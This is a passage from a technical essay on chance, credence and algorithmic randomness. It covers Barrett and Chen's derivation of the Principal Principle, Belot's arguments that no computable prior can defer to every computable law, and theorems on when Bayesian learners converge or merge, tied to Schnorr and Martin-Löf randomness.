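Step 3 of the derivation uses only the limiting frequency, so we could replace the starred law with one that only requires the frequency of heads to approach 1/2, without changing the other steps. Even 101010... satisfies that law. Barrett and Chen largely grant this, but they say that randomness still matters because it makes the law compatible with exchangeable credences. A random sequence can start with any string, whereas a law that forbade orderly strings would force the agent to treat some reorderings differently. But the frequency law also allows any initial string, so this isn't a reason to prefer the starred law.

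Randomness matters more to an agent who is unsure whether the order of outcomes is relevant. A coin that repeats its previous outcome 80% of the time also lands heads half the time in the long run. An agent who takes this hypothesis seriously can't rule it out by accepting the frequency law. The starred law does rule it out, because with this coin the pair 11 would occur 40% of the time instead of 25%. Even here, we don't need full Martin-Löf randomness. A law that fixed the limiting frequency of each pair of outcomes would exclude the Markov processes in Barrett and Chen's example.

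### Laws with zero credence

We normally calculate a credence given a law by dividing by the agent's credence in the law, which is impossible if that credence is zero. Laplace's prior gives zero credence to every exact bias, and therefore to every starred law. The four-step derivation avoids the problem by starting with the agent's credences given the law. But the problem returns when Barrett and Chen describe an agent who starts with credence spread over biases and then learns the law.

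One solution is to define the conditional credence as a limit. We suppose that the bias is within 0.1 of 1/2, then within 0.01, then within 0.001, and see what the agent's credences approach. With Laplace's prior, they approach the fair-coin measure, as Barrett and Chen want.

However, the answer can depend on how we approximate the law. An agent might give half their credence to Laplace's prior and half to Markov processes, with credence spread evenly over the two probabilities of switching. If we approximate the starred law by requiring the frequency of heads to be within δ of 1/2, the credence in both kinds of hypothesis shrinks in proportion to δ, so Markov processes keep some weight in the limit and the result is not the fair-coin measure. If we instead require the frequency of each pair to be within δ of 1/4, the credence in Markov processes shrinks faster, in proportion to δ², so their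 weight disappears in the limit and we get the fair-coin measure.

The other solution is to give the starred law positive credence from the start, for example by putting a quarter of the prior on the fair coin. Ordinary conditionalization then works without the agent having to choose an approximation. An agent can do this for every bias on a numbered list. All the computable biases can be put on one such list, but no computable prior gives positive weight to every computable bias.

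## How to choose a prior that defers to chance

Barrett and Chen's derivation concerns an agent who supposes one particular law is true. An agent who doesn't know which law is true needs a single prior that respects every law the agent might learn. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2023) asks when such a prior exists and whether a program could calculate it.

Belot represents a reductionist theory of chance as a map from sequences to measures. The measure it assigns to a sequence is that sequence's law, and a sequence with no measure is lawless. On a simple frequentist theory, for example, if the 0s in a sequence have limiting frequency r, the sequence's law is the Bernoulli measure that gives 0 a probability of r. Sequences with no limiting frequency are lawless. Belot calls the set of all sequences with a given law that law's chance hypothesis. On the frequentist theory, the hypothesis that the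 coin is fair is the set of sequences in which the frequency of 0s approaches 1/2.

A prior μ satisfies the Chance–Credence Principle if, for every law λ with chance hypothesis Λ and every event A,

μ(A | Λ) = λ(A).

This is the Principal Principle without the clause about admissible evidence. An agent who satisfied it and somehow learned which law was true would adopt that law's probabilities as credences.

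### What deference requires

Suppose a prior satisfies the principle for some theory.

1. The prior must give each chance hypothesis positive credence, since otherwise the conditional credence isn't defined. No sequence has two laws, so the hypotheses don't overlap. By the same argument that we used for single sequences, the laws therefore fit on a numbered list.
2. Let A be Λ itself. The left side of the equation is then 1, so λ(Λ) = 1. Each law must give its own chance hypothesis probability one.
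3. The credence that A and Λ are both true is μ(Λ) × μ(A | Λ), which equals μ(Λ) × λ(A). So the prior is a sum of two parts: the law λ with weight μ(Λ), and a remainder that gives Λ zero credence. The same holds for every other law.

The converse is also true. Suppose a prior is a weighted sum of all the laws, each law gives its own hypothesis probability one, and any other term in the sum gives every chance hypothesis probability zero. Conditioning on Λ then leaves only λ. If the laws can be put in a numbered list, we can give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The result is a suitable prior as long as every string has positive probability under at least one law.

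Our earlier agent, who put 1/4 of the weight on a fair coin and 3/4 on a coin that lands 0 a third of the time, defers to both laws. If this agent supposes that the frequency of 0s approaches 1/2, its credences become the fair-coin measure. But another agent might put 99% of the weight on the fair coin and 1% on the altered measure that gives 1 a probability of 0.9 on the millionth toss. The same sequences are random for both measures, so supposing that the outcomes are random for a fair coin doesn't eliminate the altered one. The agent's credence in a 1 on the millionth toss stays at 0.504 instead of becoming 0.5, which violates the principle. To defer to chance, an agent must therefore exclude some hypotheses from the start as well as include others.

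The frequentist theory has a law for every number between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many of these laws, so no prior defers to all of them. Laplace's prior, for instance, gives each exact frequency zero credence. If we keep only the computable frequencies, there are countably many laws, and suitable priors exist.

Step 2 brings back the undermining problem in finite histories, where the fair-coin measure gives every string positive probability. The New Principle avoids this problem by replacing λ(A) with λ(A | Λ), but it is very easy to satisfy. Suppose the law of each ten-toss world is the Bernoulli measure that matches its actual frequency. Given that exactly seven tosses land 0, a fair coin and a coin with a 70% chance of 0 both make the 120 possible strings equally probable. An agent whose prior is the fair-coin measure therefore satisfies the New Principle, despite never learning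 from the tosses.

### Which laws a best-system theory needs

On the best-system account, a law is part of the best summary of a world's history, so it has to be something that we could write down and compare with its rivals. To specify an arbitrary measure, we might have to list infinitely many numbers, each with infinitely many digits. In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot therefore allows only computable measures as laws, and argues that a plausible best-system theory should meet three conditions:

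- Every sequence that has a law is Martin-Löf random relative to it.
- Every computable sequence has a law.
- A computable Bernoulli measure is the law of exactly those sequences that are random for it.

We impose the first condition because a measure is a poor summary of a sequence that isn't random for it. A program that reads enough of such a sequence can reject the measure at any significance level we choose.

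The second condition is plausible because every computable sequence has at least one good candidate for its law, the Dirac measure that gives the sequence probability 1. This measure has a finite description and specifies every outcome. A simpler law may do better overall, for instance if the sequence starts with a long disorderly stretch before settling into a pattern. But it would be strange to conclude that a sequence has no law when a program can print all of it.

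The third condition is more doubtful. Suppose a sequence begins with a hundred 0s and afterwards looks like fair tosses. The law "a hundred 0s, then a fair coin" seems a better summary than the fair-coin measure, since it is more informative and only slightly more complicated. Belot replies that we think this only because we are used to short records. Once we have seen a billion runs of a billion 0s, the first hundred will no longer seem remarkable. This reply isn't decisive, because the longer law still contains information that the shorter one lacks. However, the first two conditions are enough for Belot's main result.

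We can meet all three by assigning each computable sequence its Dirac measure, assigning each sequence that is random for a computable coin the corresponding Bernoulli measure, and assigning no law to the rest. On this theory, Chaitin's Omega gets the fair-coin measure, even though we can define it in a sentence. There are countably many computable measures, and each law gives probability one to the hypothesis that it is the law. A weighted sum of all the laws is therefore a prior that defers to each of them.

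### Why no program can calculate such a prior

A computable sequence can be random for a computable measure only if the measure gives it positive probability. Otherwise the sequence would fail a test that lists its longer and longer initial segments. By the first two conditions, every computable sequence therefore has a law that gives it positive probability. A deferring prior contains all the laws, so it must give every computable sequence positive credence.

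An agent with such a prior would eventually predict every computable sequence with near certainty. Suppose the agent gives a sequence credence c, and the rest of the prior gives its first n terms probability ν(n). After n terms, the credence that the next one will also match is

(c + ν(n + 1)) / (c + ν(n)).

As n grows, ν(n) shrinks to zero, so this ratio approaches 1. If c is 1/1,000, the credence exceeds 99% once ν(n) is below 1/100,000.

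But for any computable prior, some computable sequence prevents this. We constructed one when we looked at the universal mixture, by always choosing a next outcome with credence below 2/3. The agent never becomes nearly certain of the next outcome, so the prior must have given the sequence zero credence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced this kind of diagonal argument in 1963 to show that no program that always guesses the next outcome eventually guesses right on every computable sequence. Deferring priors exist because the computable sequences fit on a numbered list. No program can print that list, so none of these priors is computable.

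Belot gives a slightly different recipe. We write 0 at the start and after every 1. After a 0, we write 1 if the agent thinks another 0 is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore never favors the right outcome after a 0.

With Laplace's prior, we begin with 0. The agent's credence in another 0 is now 2/3, so we write 1, and then 0 again. After 010 the credence in a 0 is 3/5, so we write 1. Continuing in this way gives 010101..., and the agent's credences in the outcomes that actually occur are

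1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ...

The lower values rise towards 1/2 (after 999 tosses, the credence in the 1 that comes next is 500/1001), but none of the credences exceeds 1/2, so the agent never learns the pattern.

Suppose we repair the prior by putting half the weight on 010101... and half on Laplace's prior. After the first 0, the weight on alternation rises to 2/3, and the credence in another 0 is only 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The recipe then gives a second 0, which refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's prior. From then on, the 0s outnumber the 1s whenever the last outcome was a 0, so the recipe produces 00101010.... The agent's credences again tend to 1/2. If we added this sequence to the prior too, the recipe would produce another one.

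### Coins with computable biases

The corresponding result for coins is harder to prove, because a Bernoulli measure doesn't make any particular sequence probable. Belot relies on a theorem from Porter's *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* (2019).

Suppose a computable prior gave positive weight to every computable Bernoulli measure. As we saw with the mixture of two coins, any sequence that is random for one component of a prior is also random for the prior. Each computable coin would therefore have sequences that are random for both the coin and the prior.

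Porter's theorem converts a computable measure on sequences into a computable measure on biases. It uses the fact that we can read a coin's bias from any sequence that is random for that coin. If we adapt our earlier frequency test to the coin's own bias, then the first 578 outcomes of any sequence outside the tenth set give the bias to within 0.1. Stricter versions of the test give more digits, again after a set number of outcomes. For each level of these tests, we can write a program that reads a sequence and prints the digits of the bias, assuming that the frequencies are as stable as that level requires. If they turn out not to be, the program prints 0s from then on, so it never stops producing digits.

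If we run the program on outcomes drawn from the prior, we can compute the probability of each string of printed digits, because the prior is computable and the program always prints something. By a standard theorem, if the input is random for the prior, the output is random for these new probabilities. Porter averages the resulting measures over all the levels to get one computable measure on biases. The digits of every computable bias are random relative to this measure.

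But those digits form a computable sequence, which can be random only for a measure that gives it positive probability. So a single computable measure would give positive probability to every computable sequence, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Porter also draws the stronger conclusion that for every computable prior, there is a computable bias such that no sequence is random both for a coin with that bias and for the prior. Under Laplace's prior, this is true of every computable bias, because no computable bias is random relative to the uniform weighting.

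This is why an agent with a computable prior can't give positive credence to the starred law for every computable bias.

### Agreement in the long run

Lewis expected that the credences of a reasonable person who investigated for long enough would come to match the chances. This suggests a weaker norm, which would allow credences to differ from the chances at first and require only that they converge to them.

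Belot considers two versions. A prior merges with a law if, with probability one under that law, the largest difference, across all events, between their conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as outcomes come in. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a prior merges with a law if it gives positive credence to every event that has positive probability under the law. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky later proved the converse.

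This norm allows some harmless early disagreements. If the only law is the fair-coin measure, an agent who is 90% sure that the first toss will be 0 and treats the later tosses as fair violates the Chance–Credence Principle, but agrees with the law completely after one toss. Otherwise, requiring only merging barely helps. To merge with a law, the agent must still give that law's chance hypothesis positive credence, so the laws must still fit on a numbered list. Belot also extends both arguments against computable priors to merging.

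Weak merging requires agreement only about the next outcome, which is equivalent to agreement about any fixed number of steps ahead. Laplace's prior weakly merges with every Bernoulli measure, because its credence that the next outcome will be 0 approaches the limiting frequency of 0s. But it doesn't merge with the fair-coin measure. Even after a million tosses, the fair-coin measure gives probability 1 to the event that the frequency approaches exactly 1/2, and Laplace's prior gives it 0. The two disagree only about events that depend on infinitely many tosses, so a reductionist may not much mind the disagreement.

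For a Dirac measure, weak merging means that the credence in the next term approaches 1. The diagonal argument therefore applies again, and no computable prior weakly merges with the Dirac measures of all computable sequences.

| Laws in the theory | Can any prior defer exactly? | Can a computable prior defer exactly? | Can a computable prior weakly merge with every law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dirac measure for every sequence | No | No | No |
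| A Dirac measure for every computable sequence | Yes | No | No |
| A Bernoulli measure for every limiting frequency | No | No | Yes |
| A Bernoulli measure for every computable limiting frequency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dirac measures for computable sequences, Bernoulli measures for other sequences with computable frequencies | Yes | No | No |

(One sentence in *Unprincipled* gives the wrong answer for weak merging in the second row, but Belot's table and proof are correct.) No prior, computable or not, weakly merges with every Dirac measure in the first row. If an agent eventually favors the right outcome every time, some finite beginning and the agent's later predictions determine the whole sequence, so each agent can succeed in this way on only countably many sequences.

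Weak merging is a reasonable norm for someone who thinks chances are frequencies, but it doesn't rescue the best-system theory. We also can't assume that the average of two priors that are good in this sense is good too. Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter found a prior that weakly merges with a certain Dirac measure, but whose average with another measure doesn't.

### Other kinds of credence

Some philosophers would rather use finitely additive credences, which obey the addition rule only for finitely many events at a time. This gives an agent more freedom with infinite sets. But the credence in a sequence still can't exceed the credence in any of its beginnings, so if every computable sequence has a positive finitely additive credence, the ordinary measure with the same credences in strings also gives them all positive credence. The diagonal argument then shows that no program can calculate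 even the credences in strings. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues on more general grounds that an agent limited to computable credences can't have merely finitely additive ones.

Belot also dismisses infinitesimal credences, which Lewis allowed, because rounding them to ordinary numbers gives finitely additive credences. This is too quick, since rounding turns an infinitesimal credence into zero. An agent could have fair-coin credences except for an infinitesimal weight shared among all the computable sequences. If the agent supposed that one of these sequences was the actual one, they would have the right credence in every event. Once rounded to ordinary numbers, the agent's credences in strings would be the fair-coin measure, which is computable.

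But this agent satisfies the principle without being able to learn. Each correct prediction at most roughly doubles the odds of a sequence against the fair coin, so the odds are still infinitesimal after any finite number of tosses. After seeing a million alternating outcomes, the agent would still have a credence of about 1/2 that the next toss will continue the pattern.

We get a similar result if we exempt laws to which the agent gives zero credence. An agent who is certain from the start that the coin is fair then counts as deferring to every frequentist law, because the only law that isn't exempt is the one they already accept. More sophisticated definitions of credence conditional on an event of probability zero don't solve this problem either, because the fair-coin measure passes the resulting test along with Laplace's prior.

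### Fewer laws

If a single program can calculate every law on a theory's list, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on usually give a computable prior that defers to all of them. For example, we could limit the biases to fractions and list them as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. An agent with these weights defers exactly to the law for each fraction. If the frequency of 0s approaches 1/√2, which is not a fraction, the agent's weight concentrates on fractions close to it, and the credence in the next outcome still approaches the right value. Limiting the biases to fractions therefore does very little harm when the outcomes behave like tosses of a coin.

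The drawback is greater for computable sequences. A program can list all the sequences that eventually repeat, and we can add the digits of π and any others we choose. But an unlisted sequence might match a listed one for a million terms and then diverge, and the earlier match doesn't help predict later terms. Belot notes that any workable list corresponds, in a certain sense, to a limit on how long the calculations may take. A best-system theorist might welcome this as a limit on complexity.

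The choice of list is still arbitrary, because we can always add more sequences to a list that works. The omitted sequences needn't be very complicated, because a program that calculates the agent's prior needs only a few extra lines to print a sequence that the agent will never learn to predict. If the prior is simple enough to use, it is hard to see why that sequence should have no law.

### Norms that no program can meet

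We could also accept that perfect rationality is uncomputable. Belot compares this to requiring rational agents to solve the halting problem. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty. No ordinary program can learn to predict every computable sequence, but Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum showed in 1991 that some oracles weaker than the halting oracle are enough to do it.

Lopez-Wild describes a related dispute between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends ideal norms that people can't satisfy. She argues that if we lower the standard to suit human limits, we have to decide by convention which limits excuse us, such as a poor memory, and which don't, such as a tendency to reason badly about statistics. Thorstad replies that the fixed features of an agent's mind provide a principled boundary. Lopez-Wild proposes a compromise that applies the same standard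 to everyone. Under it, a norm binds real agents only if some program could satisfy it in principle, ignoring limits on memory and speed.

Anyone who drops the requirement of computability still has to say how much uncomputability is acceptable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) studies credences about sentences in a language that can express arithmetic. Putnam wanted the language to be rich enough for science and the probabilities to be calculable by a machine. One well-known framework gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. A halting oracle would therefore be far from enough to calculate them. Mercier and colleagues find a weaker framework in which a formula can define the probabilities, but a program still can't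 calculate them.

If nobody can be perfectly rational, we can still ask who comes closer. Belot suggests ranking priors by the sets of laws they respect, with one prior better than another if it respects all the same laws and more. If respecting a law means deferring to it exactly, this ranking is absurd. For the frequentist theory, the fair-coin measure defers to one law and Laplace's prior defers to none, so an agent with the fair-coin measure, who never learns, counts as more rational than one with Laplace's prior.

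Laplace's prior is better by the standard of weak merging, which is the sensible result. If we include the Dirac laws for all computable sequences, no computable prior is best, because we can always improve it by giving a little weight to a sequence on which it fails. Once the outcomes depart from the added sequence, the agent's credences are the same as they would have been without it, so the addition does no harm in the long run. We can then use the Principal Principle as a guide to improving priors instead of a test that they pass or fail.

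### Guessing correctly without confidence

Perhaps we should ask only that the agent favor the right outcome. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that a computable Bayesian can copy the guesses of any program, including programs that sometimes give no answer.

Such programs can do things that programs which always answer can't. Suppose we number all programs, and call a sequence self-describing if it begins with k 0s and a 1, where program k prints the whole sequence. A guesser can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s to find k, and then run program k to get the remaining outcomes. It makes only one mistake on any self-describing sequence. On other sequences it may wait forever, because program k may never print anything. No computable prior can become nearly certain of the next outcome on every self-describing sequence.

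To copy a guesser, Belot starts the credence in 0 at 1/2 and runs the guesser. If it answers 0 after k steps, the credence becomes 1/2 + 1/10^(k+1), and if it answers 1, the credence becomes 1/2 − 1/10^(k+1). The agent therefore favors whatever the guesser guesses. For example, a guess of 0 after five steps gives a credence of 0.500001. If the guesser never answers, the credence stays at 1/2. We can calculate the credence as accurately as we like by running the guesser for long enough, even if we never find out whether it will answer.

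One guesser even does well on every computable sequence. It makes at most about log₂ n errors in the first n outcomes, or about 20 in the first million, although it may give no answer during an initial stretch whose length depends on the sequence. A Bayesian can copy this guesser too.

The drawback is that the agent's credences must keep returning close to 1/2. If they eventually stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2 on every sequence the agent learns, then a program can print a list that includes all those sequences, and the agent gains nothing by copying. An agent who learns every self-describing sequence in this way also can't be certain that the sequence is computable, even if they have been told that it is.

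So a Bayesian can guess as well as any other program, but guessing well doesn't amount to deferring to chance. When the law makes the next outcome certain, an agent with a credence of 0.500001 in that outcome will guess correctly, but would refuse to bet on it at odds slightly worse than even.

### Chances that depend on the agent

Krzysztof Mierzewski and Francesca Zaffora Blando respond to Belot by changing the theory of chance. According to the abstract of a 2025 Jowett Society talk on their work, we can interpret the symmetries in an agent's prior as an implicit best-system theory. For an agent with exchangeable credences, the candidate laws are the Bernoulli measures. By de Finetti's theorem, the prior is an average of these laws, so the agent obeys a version of the Principal Principle. Similar theorems cover other symmetries, and they apply whether or not the prior is computable.

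Belot's results don't undermine this version, because it doesn't require the agent to give positive credence to every law on a list fixed in advance. An agent with Laplace's prior already treats the coin's bias as an unknown chance, even though the agent gives each exact bias zero credence. Barrett and Chen point out that their approach keeps the traditional order, in which a law comes first and credences defer to it.

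A principle that everyone obeys automatically can't give anyone a reason to change their prior. The fair-coin measure is exchangeable, so an agent who starts with it also obeys the principle, even though that agent never learns from the tosses. Belot wanted deference to chance to include a willingness to learn what the chances are. To keep that requirement, Mierzewski and Zaffora Blando would have to limit how far the chances can depend on the agent's assumptions, and their abstract leaves open which limits are right for agents with computable priors.

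## How to check that a Bayesian learner will reach the truth

An agent can learn without deferring exactly to any law. Laplace's prior gives zero credence to every exact bias, yet the forecasts of an agent who starts with it approach the limiting frequency whenever that frequency exists. In 1937 Paul Lévy proved a general theorem about this kind of learning. It covers every prior and every hypothesis, but it allows a set of exceptions with prior probability zero and doesn't specify which they are. If the prior is computable, we can use algorithmic randomness to identify them.

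### Lévy's upward theorem

For any prior and any hypothesis about the sequence, with prior probability one, the agent's credence in the hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem also covers quantities that depend on the sequence, such as the number of the toss on which the first 1 appears. The agent estimates a quantity by taking its expected value given the outcomes so far. If the quantity is never negative and has a finite expected value, the estimate tends to the true value with prior probability one.

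For example, suppose an agent with Laplace's prior wonders whether the limiting frequency of 1s is above 1/2. If 60 of the first 100 tosses come up 1, the agent's credence that it is will be about 97.7%. If 600 of the first 1,000 do, that credence will be within a billionth of 1.

To prove the theorem for any hypothesis A, we approximate A with a hypothesis B that finitely many outcomes settle. We can choose B so that the two differ in truth value with prior probability at most 1/10,000. Once the agent has seen enough outcomes to settle B, the credence in A differs from B's truth value by at most the credence that A and B differ. The credence that they differ behaves like the capital of a bettor at fair odds. It starts at 1/10,000 or less, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/100 is at most 1/100. With prior probability at least 98.99%, the credence in A therefore ends up within 1/100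 of A's truth value. Choosing a better B brings this probability as close to 1 as we like, and the same argument works for any margin in place of 1/100.

### Where convergence fails

Suppose an agent with the fair-coin prior watches the sequence 0000…. The agent's credence in "all outcomes are 0" starts at zero and stays there, even though the hypothesis is true. This doesn't contradict Lévy's theorem, because the sequence has prior probability zero. In *Patterns and Probabilities*, Zaffora Blando (2020) defines an agent's success set for a quantity as the set of sequences on which the agent's estimates of that quantity converge to the truth. The remaining sequences form the failure set.

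An agent can also fail to reach the truth about a hypothesis that started with substantial credence. Consider "the first 1 appears on an odd-numbered toss". The fair-coin agent's initial credence in this is

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

After one 0 the credence falls to 1/3, because the next toss is even-numbered. After a second 0 it returns to 2/3. On the all-0 sequence the hypothesis is false, since no 1 ever appears, but the credence alternates between these values forever instead of tending to 0.

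On every sequence, the fair-coin agent fails to reach the truth about some hypothesis. If the sequence is x, for example, the agent always gives zero credence to the true hypothesis that the sequence is x. Martin-Löf had the same problem with tests, and we can use his solution here and consider only hypotheses and quantities that an algorithm can specify.

### Which sequences are safe

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, consider agents with computable priors and study quantities that are never negative and that a program can approximate from below. A hypothesis counts as a quantity that is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A program can approximate it from below if, whenever it is true, finitely many outcomes are enough to confirm it, as with the hypothesis about the first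 1.

Their main theorem concerns quantities of this kind whose expected value is computable. The agent's estimates of all of them converge to the truth on exactly those sequences that are Schnorr random relative to the agent's prior. (The theorem assumes that the sequence is at least Kurtz random.)

The agent fails on other sequences because each of them fails some Schnorr test. Let the quantity be the number of that test's sets that contain the actual sequence. Its expected value is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and we can compute it. As the outcomes come in, the agent becomes certain that the sequence is in the first set, then the second, and so on, so the estimate grows without limit. A simpler example is the number of the toss on which the first 1 appears. A fair-coin agent who has seen n 0s and no 1s estimates it as n + 2, which keeps growing if every outcome is 0.

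We can show that the agent succeeds on random sequences by having a program carry out the proof of Lévy's theorem. Take a hypothesis that finitely many outcomes can confirm, and suppose its probability is computable. A program lists the strings that confirm it, and for each k we can stop when the unlisted part of the hypothesis has probability below 1/4^k. The probability that the agent's credence in the unlisted part ever exceeds 1/2^k is then at most 1/2^k. If the agent's credence in the hypothesis doesn't converge to the truth along some sequence, its credence in the unlisted part exceeds 1/2^k at some point for infinitely many k. A program can list the strings on which this happens, so the sequence fails a Martin-Löf test. With more care, we can make the test's probabilities computable, so the sequence fails a Schnorr test too.

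Schnorr randomness often appears in convergence theorems because their proofs need approximations whose average error shrinks at a known rate. We can find that rate if we can compute the expected value of the whole quantity, because we can then tell how much each approximation still leaves out on average.

### Why Martin-Löf randomness isn't always enough

If the probability of a hypothesis is not computable, a Martin-Löf random sequence can be unsafe. Suppose the outcomes are the binary digits of Chaitin's Omega, and the hypothesis is "these are the digits of a number below Omega". A program can confirm this hypothesis whenever it is true, because the program's rising approximations to Omega eventually pass any smaller number. But the hypothesis's fair-coin probability is Omega, which is not computable.

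The hypothesis is false, since Omega is not below itself. After the fair-coin agent has seen the first n digits of Omega, its credence in the hypothesis is the number whose binary digits are the remaining digits of Omega. If those digits begin 101, for instance, the credence is at least 5/8. The credence is at least 1/2 whenever the next digit is 1, which happens about half the time, so it doesn't tend to 0.

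A Martin-Löf random sequence is density random if the agent's credences converge to the truth on it for every hypothesis that finitely many outcomes can confirm, even when the hypothesis's probability is not computable. For the fair-coin measure, density randomness is stricter than Martin-Löf randomness. Huttegger and colleagues show that density randomness also guarantees convergence for a wider class of quantities. They also study an intermediate class of quantities, and call a sequence maximal Doob random if convergence holds on it for every quantity in that class.

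| Quantities, approximable from below, that the agent estimates | Sequences on which every estimate converges to the truth |
|---|---|
| Those with a computable expected value | Schnorr random |
| Those whose square has a finite expected value and whose approximations improve very fast, though perhaps at no computable rate | Maximal Doob random |
| Those whose square has a finite expected value | Density random |

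Every Martin-Löf random sequence is maximal Doob random, and every maximal Doob random sequence is Schnorr random. Huttegger and colleagues leave open whether either converse is true. None of the three classes is known to match Martin-Löf randomness exactly.

These theorems cover every quantity in a class, so an agent can fail by this standard and still predict well. As we saw earlier, a sequence that is random for a fair coin isn't random relative to Laplace's prior. On such a sequence, an agent with Laplace's prior therefore fails to learn the value of some quantity in the class, even though the agent's forecasts for the next toss approach 1/2.

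### How long the agent has to wait

It would be more useful to know how soon the agent's estimates will be accurate. A rate of convergence gives, for any margin of error, a number of outcomes after which the estimate stays within that margin.

For quantities with a computable expected value, Huttegger and colleagues prove that a program that can look up the outcomes of a Schnorr random sequence can compute a rate. They also prove that a program can compute one without the outcomes if the sequence is computably dominated, meaning that any function computable from the sequence eventually stays below some function computable without it. Some random sequences are computably dominated, but a fair coin produces one with probability zero. The paper leaves open whether other Schnorr random sequences always have computable rates.

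We can answer part of this question with the argument we used for hypotheses with computable probabilities. On a Martin-Löf random sequence, the agent's credence in the unlisted part exceeds 1/2^k for only finitely many k. For every k larger than these, the credence in the hypothesis is within 1/2^k of the truth once the agent has seen enough outcomes to check all the listed strings. A program can calculate how many outcomes that takes, so a computable rate exists.

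The agent may not know how large k has to be before this schedule applies. But the probability that the schedule fails for any k from 11 on is at most

1/2^11 + 1/2^12 + ... = 1/1024.

Before the first toss, the agent can therefore write down a schedule for reaching the truth and be more than 99.9% confident of meeting it.

In general, no such schedule is available for quantities whose expected value is finite but not computable. Huttegger and colleagues describe a setting in which, for every density random sequence, the estimates of some quantity converge, but not at any computable rate. Their proof builds the halting problem into the quantity, so a program that computed a rate could also determine which programs halt.

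### When two agents come to agree

Two agents who see the same outcomes can also come to agree. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, one agent's prior merges with the other's if it gives positive credence to every event that the other's does.

Zaffora Blando replaces this condition with one about randomness. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, have computable priors, and every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for Ann's prior is also Martin-Löf random for Bob's. Then Bob's prior merges with Ann's. The same holds for Schnorr, computable and density randomness, but not for Kurtz randomness.

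To prove this for Martin-Löf randomness, suppose that Bob gives zero credence to some event to which Ann gives more than 1/10. Then for every n, there is a finite list of strings to which Bob gives a total credence below 1/2^n and Ann gives more than 1/10. Both priors are computable, so a program can find these lists by searching. Any sequence with beginnings on infinitely many of the lists fails a test for Bob's prior. Ann gives credence of at least 1/10 to the set of these sequences and credence one to the set of sequences that are random for her prior, so some sequence is random for her prior but not for Bob's. If there is no such sequence, Bob must give positive credence to every event that Ann does, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies.

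For example, suppose Ann has the fair-coin prior and Bob has our earlier mixture of a fair coin (weight 1/4) and a coin that lands 0 a third of the time. As we saw, every sequence that is random for the fair coin is random for the mixture, so Bob's prior merges with Ann's. After fifty 0s and fifty 1s, Bob's credence in the fair coin is about 99.2%.

If Bob were instead certain that the coin lands 0 with probability 1/3, no sequence would be random for both priors. Ann would always be certain that the frequency of 0s tends to 1/2, and Bob that it tends to 1/3. Zaffora Blando calls this polarization, because their largest disagreement stays at its maximum however many outcomes they see.

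Agreement about randomness is sufficient for merging but not necessary. Zaffora Blando uses a result by Laurent Bienvenu and Wolfgang Merkle to describe a prior that gives zero credence to exactly the same events as the fair-coin prior. The two priors therefore merge, but a particular sequence is random with respect to one and not the other.

### Agreement about the next outcome

Weak merging requires agreement only about the next outcome. In their paper on weak merging, Huttegger and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one agent gives the next 0 a probability of p and the other gives it q, the divergence is

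D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Before the first toss, Ann's forecast for a 0 is 1/2 and the original Bob's is 3/8, so the divergence is about 0.032.

The agents' total disagreement is the sum of their divergences along a sequence. Huttegger and colleagues fix one computable prior and compare it with every computable prior for which the expected total, calculated from the fixed prior, is finite. They prove that the actual total is finite in all these comparisons exactly when the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fixed prior. If they include only comparisons where the expected total is also computable, they get the Schnorr random sequences instead. The convergence theorems also match Schnorr randomness with computable expected values, but those earlier matches did not include Martin-Löf randomness.

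For Ann and the original Bob, the expected total is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the actual total is finite on every sequence that is Schnorr random for a fair coin. The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and an agent with Laplace's prior, because their expected total after n tosses grows roughly as half of ln n. Their forecasts still approach each other, but too slowly for the total to be finite.

Vovk's 1987 theorem is about a single sequence and a single pair of computable measures. We saw earlier that if a sequence is random for both, their forecasts eventually agree. The full theorem also specifies how quickly they must agree. If a sequence is Martin-Löf random for one measure, it is random for the other exactly when the sum of

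(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²

over all outcomes is finite. This expression is the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts.

A fair coin and a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(4n) on toss n have the same random sequences, because the squared distance on toss n is close to 1/(16n²), and these terms have a finite sum. If the second coin's probability is instead 1/2 + 1/(4√n), the squared distance is close to 1/(16n). The sum is only about 0.9 after a million tosses, but it grows without limit, so no sequence is random for both coins. The forecasts approach each other in both cases, so weak merging alone doesn't show that two agents agree about which sequences are random.

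Akio Fujiwara noted that Vovk's theorem fails if we replace the squared Hellinger distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This doesn't conflict with the result on weak merging, which compares one measure with a class of others.

### Solomonoff's mixture on random sequences

Solomonoff's universal mixture should be a good test of these ideas, because Levin's theorem uses it to define Martin-Löf randomness. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable measure governs the outcomes, the mixture's forecasts converge to that measure's with probability one. Suppose the mixture gives the true measure a weight of w, and take the squared difference between their probabilities for a 0 at each step. The expected sum of these squares is at most half of ln(1/w). For a weight of 1/2^50, this is about 17.3, so the expected number of times the forecasts differ by 0.1 or more is at most 1,733.

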